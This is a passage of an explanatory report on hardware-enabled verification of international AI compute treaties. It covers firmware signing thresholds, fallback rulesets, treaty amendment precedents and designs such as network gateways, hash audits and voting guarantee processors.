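- Timestamp keys sign a short-lived statement of which list is the latest. They usually sit on an online server because they sign so often.

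A thief with only the timestamp key could hide a new version from devices for a while, but could not make them install a malicious file. Sigstore distributes its own keys through TUF, and three of its five root keyholders must sign any change to those keys.

Uptane adapts this design for cars. An image repository, with its most important keys offline, signs all approved firmware. A director repository, with online keys, specifies what each car should install. A car installs firmware only if both repositories list it. Whoever runs the director can therefore quickly move cars to a different version, but only to one that the holders of the offline keys have already signed.

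Treaty approvers could use the same division. Without time pressure, they would review two complete versions, the normal firmware and a simpler one with fewer features, and sign both under the full threshold. In an emergency, two approvers could move all devices to the simpler version within hours, and no device would run code that the others had not reviewed. A separate team should write the simpler version, or it might contain the same flaw as the normal firmware. The switch should expire after a few weeks so that two approvers could not keep a rival's devices on slower firmware indefinitely.

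FlexHEG's designers consider a more permanent fallback called a baseline ruleset. A device with expired firmware would switch to it instead of shutting down. The ruleset might allow any computation in a small cluster with slow network links, or let the device keep running certain models that authorities had already approved. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* compares the ruleset to a bill of rights, since no group of approvers could take it away. It would also make short licences and halts easier to accept, because a device that missed an update could still do some work. But the study considers the ruleset too difficult for early versions of the technology.

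If nobody can revoke a fallback, approvers can patch its flaws only if the host cooperates, as Petrie and Aarne point out. To close a flaw, the approvers must be able to make devices reject the flawed version, which would also let them revoke the fallback. Without that ability, the host can keep using the flawed version even after the approvers release a corrected one. Suppose the fallback allows clusters of up to 100 accelerators, but a bug lets a larger cluster pass as several small ones. Any host could then let its normal firmware expire on purpose and train without limits for the life of the hardware.

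The parties could require all the approvers to agree before the fallback is replaced. Each major state would keep its protection, and the approvers could still fix flaws that none of them wanted to keep. The parties should also make the fallback small enough to verify formally. A circuit that physically slowed the network link would be harder to bypass than a firmware limit, but a fault in the circuit would be just as permanent.

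### When the state using the flaw blocks the patch

Suppose all five approvers must sign every patch. State A finds a flaw that makes devices undercount operations. State B has been exploiting the flaw for months and refuses to sign. B can avoid admitting this by saying that its review is unfinished or that it suspects a back door in the patch.

The usual remedy for a refusal is to let a majority extend the current version, but that would not work here because the current version contains the flaw. If the others extend it, B can keep cheating. If they let it expire, every honest state's chips stop, while B's may keep running if the flaw also lets B avoid the expiry check.

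A could demonstrate the flaw to the other approvers on a jointly held device, so they would not have to take A's word for it and B would find its delay harder to explain. But the demonstration would reveal the flaw to every approver that did not already know about it. If A accused B of using the flaw, A might also have to explain how it knew.

Meanwhile, A could stop accepting reports from B's devices and request inspections of B's sites, along with their power records and network data, without needing any signature. B could refuse these requests, but that would be a visible breach if the treaty gave A the right to make them.

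The parties could also reduce the problem in advance by requiring four of five signatures for patches, so that B would need an ally to block one. Excluding a state from the vote when others accuse it of cheating would be worse, because any group could then remove a rival's veto by making an accusation. Lowering the threshold whenever somebody demonstrates a flaw has a similar weakness, because a state could withhold a flaw until it wanted an easier vote.

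If all of this fails, A can leave the agreement, and the time this takes affects whether B would cheat in the first place. *International Security Applications* analyses the choice with a deliberately simple model of two rival states. The model gives continued cooperation a value of 1, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe a value of 0. Cheating first pays only if

W × (1 − p) × q > 1

where W is the value of winning an AI race, p is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and q is the chance that the first state to cheat wins if it does not. If W is 1.5 and p is 10%, cheating pays only when q is above about 74%. If W is 2, the threshold falls to about 56%. A vetoed patch makes cheating more attractive because B's lead, and with it q, can grow for as long as the flaw stays open.

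If the devices only report, A can resume the forbidden work as soon as it loses confidence in B. If they enforce the rules, A's chips stay locked by firmware that A cannot change without B's signature. A would first have to defeat the protections on its own devices, while B, having already bypassed them, kept its lead.

To shorten that delay, the treaty could give each state a release key for the devices registered to it. The devices would accept the release only after it had appeared in the transparency log for a fixed number of days, so the other states would have warning. But any state could then free its own chips from the rules by giving notice and waiting out that period.

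## Changing the rules that devices enforce

A release key lets a state withdraw from the rules. States that want to stay will still need to change the rules, because a limit that is safe for this year's AI may be too loose next year. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, published the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to train an AI to a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, states would have to cut a limit of 10^26 operations by about 24% every three months to keep it equally strict. The draft would also restrict research into more efficient training, partly to slow this trend.

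### Agreements that report and agreements that enforce

In a verification-based agreement, the devices only produce evidence. States agree on written norms, use the devices to show that they comply, and retaliate against a state that breaks the norms, probably by abandoning them too. In a ruleset-based agreement, the devices themselves block forbidden computations.

To change a verification-based agreement, states must agree on new obligations, and engineers then update the devices to check them. Under a ruleset, once enough approvers sign a lower limit, every device that installs the update enforces it. The approvers therefore act as a legislature, but no court can suspend their rules and no official can overlook a breach. Petrie and colleagues note that whoever sets the rules can very easily exert great power over how people use the devices. *International Security Applications of Flexible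 Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives the example of a group of states that throttles a type of chip or AI model used mainly by one rival, perhaps to make that rival share its technology.

Rules for devices are also harder to write than ordinary laws. The approvers would need a program that can decide whether any computation is dangerous using only what the chip can observe, but the danger often depends on how someone later uses the result. The designers suggest that devices block a few kinds of training outright and that states share verifiable safety test results for other powerful models.

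Petrie and colleagues describe a milder option, the binding commitment, in which each state sets rules only for its own chips. The owner puts chips under a ruleset that nobody can lift for a fixed time, and the devices prove this to other states. Two rivals with 100,000 chips each could take turns committing 10,000 at a time, so that neither would ever have committed over 10,000 more chips than the other. They would renew each commitment well before it expired, so a refusal to renew would give some warning.

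### Which kind is more stable

FlexHEG's designers judge that a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable. They rely on the two-state model described earlier, in which the agreement is stable if

W × (1 − p) × q < 1

Here W is the value of winning an AI race relative to keeping the agreement, p is the risk that the race ends in catastrophe, and q is the chance that the first party to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. If W is 1.5 and p is 10%, the threshold for q is 0.74.

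Those inputs are reasoned guesses. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size would put W between 2 and 10, while one content with its present position would put it near 1. For p, the designers started from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They raised the figure because an uncontrolled race would be more dangerous than the average future and could end in a great-power war.

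The two kinds of agreement differ mainly in q. If devices only report, a state that catches a cheat can respond at once, which keeps q near 50%. The expected value of cheating is then 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.68, well below 1. If devices enforce the rules, the state has to break the locks on its own chips before it can respond. If that delay raised q to 80%, cheating would be worth 1.08 and the agreement would be unstable.

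*International Security Applications* contains an error that could mislead a negotiator. It states that cooperation is stable for every value of q once p, the risk of catastrophe, exceeds 1/W, but the correct threshold from the inequality is 1 − 1/W. If W is 4, the printed threshold is 25% and the correct one is 75%. At a 30% risk, which the printed formula would treat as safe, a state certain to win would value cheating at 2.8.

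The model also assigns losing to a rival the same value as extinction. As the designers acknowledge, most states would rather be conquered than destroyed, which makes racing more attractive. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold of 0.74 would fall to about 0.68. A state that is already ahead may not want to join an agreement. With W at 1.5 and an 80% chance of winning, it gains from one only if it estimates the risk of catastrophe at more than about 17%, or if its rival offers concessions.

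The best argument for a ruleset is that it cannot collapse overnight. When a verification-based agreement fails, every state still has unrestricted chips that it can use for the most dangerous work the same day. Under a ruleset, a state that makes its own chips could leave only gradually, by building new ones without guarantee processors, which would give other states time to react. The designers accept that verification alone would be dangerous if a state could gain a decisive advantage within hours of breaking the rules, but in April 2025 they did not find this plausible. Their preference for verification depends on that judgement, so states would have to revisit the judgement as AI improved.

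### Vetoes, majorities and extensions

The designers propose a basic configuration for states that do choose a ruleset. Every approver must sign each change. Each version of the firmware lasts for a set time, such as three months. If the approvers cannot all agree on a successor, a majority can extend the current version. The approvers would be a few major states or blocs, whose public keys the manufacturer would load during assembly. Smaller states could act together as one approver.

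Requiring every signature makes it hard for one group to write rules against another, but it also lets the approver most willing to take risks decide when the rules tighten. Suppose five approvers would accept a new limit once the estimated chance of disaster without it exceeded 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 30% respectively. If all five must sign, the limit passes only when the estimate exceeds 30%. Under a 4-of-5 rule it would pass above 10%, and under a 3-of-5 rule above 5%. A veto protects whatever rule is already in force, so it favours risk-takers if the agreement starts out permissive and cautious states if it starts out strict.

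The main alternative to a veto is to pass rules by a supermajority, with some states holding more votes than others. Even a large multinational company might have enough leverage to obtain a vote. No single state could then block the others from responding to a danger or use a veto to protect its own lead. A state might accept this if it could not predict whether it would be in the majority or the minority. But the designers expect major states to hold out for enough votes to block changes alone, which would in effect restore the veto.

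Without extensions, an approver with a veto could stop every chip by refusing to sign the next version. Its own chips would stop too, so the threat is most believable from a state that has few AI chips or has secretly disabled the rules on them. If a majority of approvers can extend the current firmware, a single approver can only block changes to the rules. With three approvers, two could still let the firmware lapse and make demands of the third. Allowing any one approver to extend it would prevent this but make secret extensions easier.

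The designers also consider the case for keeping the hold-up power. AI development could affect everyone, so perhaps it should continue only while all the major stakeholders consent. A minority could then refuse in order to press for safer rules or a fairer share of the benefits. This would be easier to accept if expiry stopped only the chips used for AI research. Chips that ran existing models could fall back on permanent basic rules, so a dispute between two governments over training limits would not shut down a hospital's software.

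### Adjusting a number within a range

Petrie and Aarne suggest that an update to the whole system might need a supermajority, while a change to a parameter file, within a specified range of values, might need only a smaller majority. For example, all five approvers could sign firmware that accepts any training limit between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and three of them could then choose the number. If training efficiency kept tripling every year, the approvers would need a new range after just over two years.

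A small majority can still do harm inside the range. If only one state trains models above 10^25 operations, three others could cut the limit to that level and stop its work without affecting their own. The firmware could also restrict how fast the limit changes. If the limit could fall by at most 10% a month, going from the top of the range to the bottom would take about 22 months, giving the targeted state time to object.

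### Changing who signs

Dalrymple wants the devices to have "a quorum to change the quorum", so that the scheme could begin with one country and become multilateral without new hardware. The first country would have to approve the change that ended its sole control. Other states could use attestation to check that the devices had installed the new list of approvers, but they would also need to know that no device could still run the older firmware, which accepted changes approved by the first country alone.

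Removing an approver is harder. If every approver must agree to any change to the list, a state that leaves the treaty keeps a veto over rules that no longer bind it. If the agreement of all the others is enough, four of five approvers could expel the fifth, three of the remaining four could expel another, and so on until one state signed alone. A fixed minimum of four signatures for any change to the list would stop this after the first expulsion, because all four remaining approvers would have to agree to the next one.

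Admitting a state can also make it harder for existing approvers to block an update. Under a 4-of-5 rule, two refusals are enough, but after a sixth approver joins, blocking takes three unless the parties also raise the threshold to five.

### Binding future rule-makers

States may want a guarantee that nobody will later use the mechanism against them. The easiest guarantee to build is a ratchet, under which rules can only loosen. The designers point out that the parties could get this by not forcing updates, since owners would install only those that gave them more freedom. They imagine using a ratchet after a major AI accident. New devices would start by forbidding all large computations, and the approvers would add exceptions as they learned which computations were safe. The devices might go first to data centres that only run approved models.

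The drawback is that nobody can tighten a rule that turns out to be too weak, or force owners to fix a bug. The rule would also weaken over time as training took less compute. If the compute needed to train a given model kept falling threefold each year, after four years a fixed limit of 10^24 operations would allow models that would have needed about 8 × 10^25 operations at the start.

A more ambitious design would let rules restrict future rules, for instance by forbidding any update that makes devices report to a government. Petrie and colleagues consider this most likely infeasible in early versions. The approvers would need a formal language for writing rules, with exact definitions of terms such as "back door" and "phoning home". The language would have to be rich enough to express rules nobody has thought of yet, but simple enough for people to work out everything a ruleset could do.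 The approvers would also need a bottom layer of firmware to check each new ruleset against those definitions. Nobody could update this layer, so it would have to be correct from the first day.

It is difficult to define which rules to ban. A ban on rules that name a particular state would still allow a rule against chips with a certain memory speed, even if only one state used them. A ban on devices sending messages would still allow a rule that made the owner type in a code available only from a government office. Petrie and colleagues add that even with the technology, the people who set the rules might not choose to restrict themselves.

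A guaranteed minimum for the training limit would require fixing how the device counts operations. The fixed layer could use a simple comparison to reject any file that set the limit below 10^24 operations. But a later update could change how the device counts them, so that a small run appeared large. To prevent this, the fixed layer would have to do the counting as well, and the approvers could then never correct a mistake in the counting.

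The baseline ruleset, which always permits some computing, would also protect states, because a state that lost a vote could let the new rules expire on its devices and continue under the baseline. That would make majority voting easier to accept and might remove the need for extension votes. The designers doubt that the baseline would satisfy a major power, which would not accept being shut out of frontier AI research indefinitely.

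They also call the baseline technically very difficult because nobody could force an owner to patch it. Petrie and Aarne add that the level is hard to choose, because a generous baseline leaves little for the agreement to govern and a very low one is hardly better than none. The approvers could also sign particular workloads as permanently allowed, such as running one well-tested model. A state able to sign alone could exempt itself this way, and people may discover what a model can do only long after it has been irrevocably approved.

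### Can rules change every ten minutes?

Dalrymple wants the devices to receive new rules about every 10 minutes. He also wants updates to be able to restrict future rules irreversibly.

Several states could not review new rules at that speed. In the earlier example, reviewing a patch took 10 days, or 1,440 ten-minute intervals. Each state could hand the job to software, including AI models, but a rival that learned to fool a state's software could obtain that state's genuine signature on a rule the state would have rejected. Formal proofs are a better tool. A new ruleset could come with a proof that it stays within limits every state had approved without time pressure, and each state's computer would check the proof before signing. Even that might be slow, since checking the proof for the larger part of the verified DICE code took just over 11 minutes.

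Fast updates are therefore safe only if something reliable limits what they can contain. Dalrymple wants policies that bind their successors, which would provide that limit. But two months after his talk, this was the feature that Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, judged most likely infeasible for early devices.

A less ambitious version looks workable now. The approvers could approve a short menu of rulesets in advance, as with the fallback firmware described earlier. One might be the normal rules, another might ban training above 10^25 operations, and a third might allow only existing models to run. The ten-minute message would name the ruleset in force, and a stricter choice would lapse after a few days unless the full group confirmed it. The message would not help if no ruleset on the menu suited the danger, and people would still have to notice the emergency and decide what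 to do. Even the draft superintelligence agreement, which sets its dispute deadlines in hours and days, gives a state 36 hours just to acknowledge another's concern.

### How treaties change their technical rules

Diplomats have long separated technical changes from amendments that each country must ratify. Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure for administrative and technical changes to its annexes. The Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation. If it recommends a change, member states have another 90 days to object, and an approved change normally takes effect 180 days after the director-general announces it, so the process can last about a year. If a state objects, the full conference can decide, by a two-thirds vote if it fails to reach consensus. The procedure cannot be used to change the detailed rules on challenge inspections, which are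 short-notice visits that a state can demand when it suspects another of violating the convention. In October 2018 Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding Novichok nerve agents to the convention's strictest list, and the change took effect in June 2020.

The Montreal Protocol, which phases out ozone-depleting chemicals, has a procedure much like a parameter with a set range. Its parties can speed up the cuts for chemicals already on its lists through an "adjustment", which needs no new round of ratification. In 2007 they used one to bring forward the phase-out of a large group called HCFCs by ten years. If consensus fails, they can adopt an adjustment by two-thirds of those voting, including majorities of both the developing countries and the other parties. The adjustment binds even the states that voted against it. Adding a new family of chemicals requires an amendment,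 which binds only the states that ratify it.

Firmware approval could require a double majority. Suppose there are two blocs of three states, and an update needs signatures from at least two states in each bloc. Neither bloc could then change a rule alone, and no single state could block a change, although two states from the same bloc could. A device that already counts separate signatures would need only a few more lines of code to check this.

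New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, set up a Bilateral Consultative Commission through which the two countries could change the treaty's protocol without ratification, as long as the changes did not affect substantive rights or obligations. Both had to agree, so the commission could do nothing once one side stopped attending. Russia postponed a session in late 2022, suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and had not returned when the treaty expired in February 2026. If the two countries had written the limits into firmware that expired after three months, with no extensions and every approver required to sign each new version, the devices would have locked down within months of Russia's refusal to sign.

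The draft superintelligence agreement gives a single official more power than any of these treaties does. Its Executive Council, initially the United States and China, acts only by consensus, and each member can veto the decisions of a technical body of expert staff. But the director-general, who heads that body, can immediately change the training limits, the chip cluster size that requires monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research if delay would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. The draft does not make clear whether a Council member could veto the change before then.

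| Arrangement | What can change without ratification | Who must agree | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Technical and administrative parts of the annexes | No state objects, or two-thirds of the conference | About a year |
| Montreal Protocol | Cuts in chemicals already listed | Consensus, or two-thirds with a majority in both groups of countries | About a year |
| New START | Protocol details that do not affect substantive obligations | Both countries | No fixed period |
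| Draft superintelligence agreement | Training limits, cluster size, restricted research | The director-general for 30 days, then the United States and China | Immediate |
| FlexHEG's basic configuration | Any rule in the firmware | Every approver | As long as the approvers take to review and sign |

The draft would at first rely mainly on inspectors inside data centres, who can apply a new threshold the next morning. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each training run above 10^22 operations, so each country could veto individual runs as well as the rules. If devices later took over enforcement, the director-general could hold a key for a parameter file that expired after 30 days.

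That key should only be able to tighten the limits, because a mistaken tightening delays developers by a month, while a model trained during a mistaken loosening still exists afterwards. In 30 days, the earlier example site with 10,000 accelerators could do about 2.6 × 10^25 operations, or 26 times the draft's limit of 10^24.

### When the code and the text disagree

Sooner or later, a device will apply a rule that differs from the treaty's wording. The draft treaty defines the size of a training run as the number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. Suppose a programmer forgets the 16-bit conversion, and a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^23 operations on 32-bit numbers. If each of those equals two 16-bit operations, the run's size under the treaty is 1.2 × 10^24, which exceeds the limit, but the device certifies the run as compliant.

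The developer's government could argue that every party had approved the code, so the code shows what they meant. This argument is serious because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to take account of later agreements between the parties about what a treaty means, and a set of signatures on a ruleset looks rather like one. Negotiators should therefore settle the question in advance. When a treaty exists in several languages, the Vienna Convention lets the parties choose which version prevails if they differ. The parties could treat the code as another language version, declare that the written text prevails, and agree not to punish a state for relying in good faith on a certificate issued before the error was discovered.

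Such a clause works for devices that only report, because officials can disregard a certificate. It helps much less when the device enforces its rules. If the programmer had made the opposite mistake and the device blocked a lawful training run, the developer could not proceed until the approvers signed a correction. A rival that benefited from the delay could refuse to sign, and a majority extension would prolong the faulty rule. The parties could require every approver to sign a correction once an arbitration panel had found an error, but the device cannot make them comply. The draft superintelligence agreement would send the dispute to its Executive Council, where the rival might also hold a veto.

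Disagreement can also arise because the treaty and the device have different voting rules. Suppose the parties can change a limit by a two-thirds vote, as under the Montreal Protocol, but the device needs every approver's signature. A state that lost the vote could still block the change by withholding its signature. If the treaty requires unanimity and the device accepts three signatures out of five, three states can change the rule the device enforces without amending the treaty. The thresholds in the firmware should match those in the treaty, and a change to one should take effect only with a matching change to the other.

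The same mismatch can arise inside a country when its parliament has ratified a limit of 10^26 operations but a ministry official holds a key that can help change it. Governments would need laws on which updates their key-holders may sign alone and which must go back to the legislature.

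## Designs in which each party runs its own device

Rival states need to approve firmware jointly only because they share a device. The host and the inspecting party could instead each install a device that they build, sign and update themselves. They would feed both devices the same evidence and compare the results, without approving each other's firmware or trusting each other's reports.

Cankaya and colleagues designed the network gateway mentioned at the start on this principle. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya extends the principle to a whole system and recommends that researchers largely stop trying to make processors that two rival states can both trust. He argues that nuclear arms control researchers have tried this for three decades and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The paper is a working draft for the Machine Intelligence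 Research Institute, and he published it partly so that experts would point out its mistakes.

### The gateway on the outside link

The gateway sits just inside the point where the data centre decrypts traffic from outside, so it handles readable data.

1. A unit called an active warden overwrites the parts of each packet that a sender can choose freely, such as port numbers, and releases the packets on a fixed schedule.
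2. The inspecting party's processor hashes the contents of each agreed group of packets.
3. The host's equipment receives the hashes and sends them on at fixed times, which removes any message hidden in their timing or in the light itself.
4. Optical splitters give each side a copy of what the other sent. The host recomputes the hashes from its own record of the traffic, and the inspecting party's processor checks that the host passed them on unchanged.

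The warden replaces values the client chooses, such as port numbers, with random ones because a client outside could otherwise send one bit per connection by choosing port 5000 or port 5001. At 1,000 connections a second, that adds up to about 10 MB a day. Neither side can be allowed to pick the random values alone, so the two sides commit to numbers and combine them, as with the seeds for FPGA layouts.

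A splitter can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together so that light divides between them. It has no logic to corrupt, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope.

The inspecting party later picks hashes at random and asks the host to account for them. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token (a word or part of a word), and an AI model writes answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. To account for it, the host sends both prompts and both answers to a secure facility, which regenerates the 150 packets and hashes them again. If the host had misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random challenges would expose it about 96% of the time, regardless of the data centre's size.

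### What the team simulated and what it estimated

The team has not built the gateway and has no measured costs for it. Its Python simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, and a single 100-gigabit link is more than 2,500 times faster. The case for feasibility relies on parts that others have built, including wardens that run at 100 gigabits per second and the network taps that stock exchanges use to record trades. The team calculates that twelve hashing circuits could handle about 410 gigabits per second and would fill roughly 13% of an FPGA costing about $4,000.

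Storage would cost more. The team considers 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, with each token sent in its own packet and each packet hashed separately. In a year, the inspecting party would collect 200 petabytes of hashes and the host would have to keep 1,260 petabytes of traffic. The host's hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, which the team puts below 1% of the cost of the data centre. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic. Hashing 150 packets at a time would cut the inspecting party's hashes to about 1.3 petabytes.

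### Re-running the work on three systems

The hashes provide a fixed record of what passed through the link, but someone still has to determine whether the work behind it was allowed. Cankaya proposes doing this in a sealed area inside the host's data centre, possibly as small as three server racks. The area would contain at least three computer systems, belonging to the host, the inspecting party and a third party. The systems would come from different suppliers and run different software.

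Splitters deliver the host's original data to all three systems. Each system checks the data against the hashes, repeats the AI computation and screens it against the treaty's rules. An answer leaves the room only if the systems agree, and both sides receive the same copy.

Rerunning AI work quickly requires AI chips, which are so complicated that most states cannot vouch even for their own. Cankaya's design therefore uses a small, simple computer to give each chip its instructions and inputs. This computer withholds the output that the host claimed, so a compromised chip cannot copy it to fake a match.

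### Three guarantee processors that vote

Petrie and Aarne suggest a version of the same idea for flexHEG. Each device would contain three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, all running the same instructions, and would compare their outputs. If one output differed, the device would use the result from the other two. Engineers already use redundant processors in aircraft and trains to catch faults.

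Giving each bloc its own processor protects the parties from a dishonest chip maker but not from dishonest firmware. If enough approvers signed a malicious update that certified an oversized training run, all three processors would run it and vote for the false report. To remove the need for joint signatures, each bloc would have to write and sign the firmware for its own processor.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a design in which two blocs would each design and manufacture a processor to the same specification, and the device could lock down whenever the outputs differed. Either bloc could stop the chips by making its own processor give a different output. A two-out-of-three vote avoids this but lets any two makers collude to outvote the third, the same trade-off as with k-of-n signatures.

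| | Gateway | Three systems in a sealed room | Three voting guarantee processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware in common | None | Screening programs | All of it |
| Parts that both sides must trust | Splitters and other optical parts | Optical parts and the room itself | Comparison circuit and enclosure |
| If results differ | Investigation | No answer leaves, then investigation | The majority decides |
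| State of development | Python simulation | Working draft | Suggestion in a design study |

### What happens to the signing problem

When each party runs its own device, a state that signs malicious firmware for its device mostly deceives itself. The host could make its own equipment approve everything, but the inspecting party's equipment would still produce the correct hashes. Each state can also patch its device without anyone else's approval. The devices do not need identical builds, and different code is safer because a single bug is less likely to affect every device.

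The parties must still agree on a method, because their devices have to use the same hash function and group packets in the same way. If one side switched from 100 packets per hash to 150 a day before the other, that day's hashes would not match. A change therefore works only when both sides adopt it, so either side can block it. Blocking a change does not stop anyone's chips, because nothing expires, but it can leave a weakness in place, as vetoing a patch can.

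The sealed room's screening programs have to change as the rules change. Before using a program, the small trusted computers could check that both the host and the inspecting party have signed it, which Cankaya considers simple enough for them to do. This is joint approval again, but safer, because each side checks the signatures on a computer it built.

The results of the computation also have to be identical, which is difficult with AI chips. They round as they add, so the order of addition affects the answer. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 if the chip adds from left to right, because it rounds 100.4 down each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101.

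Cankaya argues in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) that if the host records a few facts, such as the chip model, the software versions and how many requests the chip processed together, another computer can reproduce the rounding exactly. He has demonstrated this with a small language model but has not optimised the software for speed.

If the parties tolerate small differences instead, the host can hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token would get past the checks. In the worst case, a 200,000-GPU cluster could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send a one-terabyte model in under three days. They consider this by far the largest remaining gap in the gateway.

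### The shared parts

Both devices can work perfectly and still miss cheating if the host routes a cable around the splitter, because they would hash incomplete data. The gateway also works only if data cannot leave the building any other way, including by radio or through power lines. Cankaya accepts that guards, cameras and sensors would have to watch the site continuously, and that inspectors would need to check the optical parts at random. The inspecting party therefore needs lasting physical access to the host's data centre, which brings problems with seals and custody.

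The gateway needs no shared comparison circuit because each side compares the hashes on its own equipment. Voting processors do need one, and its maker could rig it to report agreement when the processors disagree. The flexHEG designers suggest placing the circuit inside several nested enclosures, each made by a different bloc. They accept that redundancy would raise costs, perhaps from 5% of the AI chip's price to 10%.

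States without their own device gain less. When several parties repeat a computation, the result is reliable if at least one of them is honest, but, as *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes, a single outsider cannot verify it. A small state would have to trust that the larger ones were not colluding.

### The host's fear of leaks

The inspecting party's processor reads all the traffic, so the host has to control what that processor sends out. The host can check every hash, but the hashes may still reveal information. If each hash covered a packet with one token, there might be only about 200,000 possible packets. The inspecting party could hash them all in advance and look up the AI's answers in a list. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least 10 tokens in each message or hashing many packets together.

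The sealed room is more dangerous for the host because the inspecting party's computers there handle model weights and customers' data. Cankaya warns that even a few bits of leakage could matter. A malicious computer could deliberately give a wrong answer, and the inspecting party would learn one bit from the resulting failure.

The choice of which check to spoil could leak more information, just as a guarantee processor's choice of when to answer could. If the parties tolerated one failure a week among 1,000 checks, six months would be enough to leak a 256-bit key. Releasing only one result for the whole week would extend this to almost five years. Cankaya proposes allowing each party a fixed number of faults and investigating if a party exceeds it.

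Zero-knowledge proofs are a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, so they would keep the inspecting party's computers away from the data. Cankaya calculates from published speeds for a 13-billion-parameter model that if 100 GPUs made such proofs for a fleet of 200,000 GPUs, a day with no failed checks could rule out misreporting of more than 0.028% of the fleet's requests. He still treats proofs as a fallback until they become more practical, because they do not yet reproduce the rounding of AI chips.

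### Cheating or malfunction

A mismatch alone doesn't show whether the host lied, a cosmic ray flipped a bit, or the screening software made a mistake. Cankaya points out that the threat of detection will no longer deter cheating if the parties readily accept malfunction as an excuse, but the agreement will soon collapse if they treat every fault as a violation. He cites the mistaken claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence.

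A host that cannot produce data matching a recorded hash has clearly failed the challenge. If the data match but the repeated computation gives a different output, the host may have made a false declaration or the equipment may have failed. If the three systems disagree, any of their owners may be at fault.

The number of failures helps the inspecting party distinguish misreporting from honest faults. Suppose that honest faults spoil one check in 10,000 and the inspecting party makes 3,200 checks a day. It would expect about two failures a week. A host that misreported 0.1% of its records would cause about 22 more, too many to attribute to chance. A host that misreported 0.01% would cause only about two more, and the inspecting party might need a month or longer to be confident that something was wrong. The parties should therefore measure the normal fault rate in a trial before the agreement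 starts.

The parties also need a fixed procedure for disputes, which Cankaya leaves open. They could repeat the disputed check on all the systems, then repeat it on spare hardware, and finally take the suspect machine apart together. The recorded hash prevents the host from changing the data between attempts. But if the second attempt succeeds, nobody can tell a random fault from a deliberate one, so the parties would have to count it against the allowance and continue.

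### Detection without enforcement

These designs detect violations after they happen. The gateway could physically cut the data centre's connection, but it processes only packets and hashes, which don't show whether the work behind them was legal. The inspecting party learns that later, from a sample. Training could also continue inside the building even if no results came out. Cankaya and colleagues plan further taps on the links between the AI chips, but those links carry far more data.

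Enforcement would depend on people. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a regime in which inspectors have the hardware powered off when verification cannot provide assurance, then confirm that it stays off. As a last resort, the whole site shuts down. This works only if the host lets the inspectors act, whereas a ruleset in firmware works without anyone's cooperation at the time. The devices also provide no evidence about chips at sites the host never declared, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of an agreement to fail as dangerous AI comes to need less computing power.

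### Why flexHEG's designers still prefer a common design

Petrie and Aarne want devices that can make promises about future use as well as report on past use, which requires the devices to control the AI chip. Two blocs could do this with matching processors, but each would have to give the other the power to stop the chips. *International Security Applications* treats redundancy mainly as an option for states that struggle to cooperate. It suggests that redundancy would work best with only two blocs, and leaves the complicated details of connecting the processors for later work.

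They also expect cooperation to make back doors harder to hide. People have long suspected that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. If rival experts had to justify every choice to each other, a choice with no good technical reason would stand out. This scrutiny matters most for the secure enclosure, because engineers can prove a small program correct but not a physical barrier.

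The designers suggest that rival blocs could build the enclosures for each other's chips, which would give both a reason to make the enclosures hard to break. They reject the same swap for guarantee processors because a bloc could hide a flaw in the licensing mechanism and use it to restrict its rival's chips.

A common design would take longer to deploy than separate devices. Petrie and Aarne estimate that AI chips with built-in guarantee processors would displace the others in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. Cankaya wants equipment that states could add to existing data centres within weeks or months. If that proves possible, states could monitor one another's largest sites with separate devices while they argued over who should sign the firmware for a shared one.
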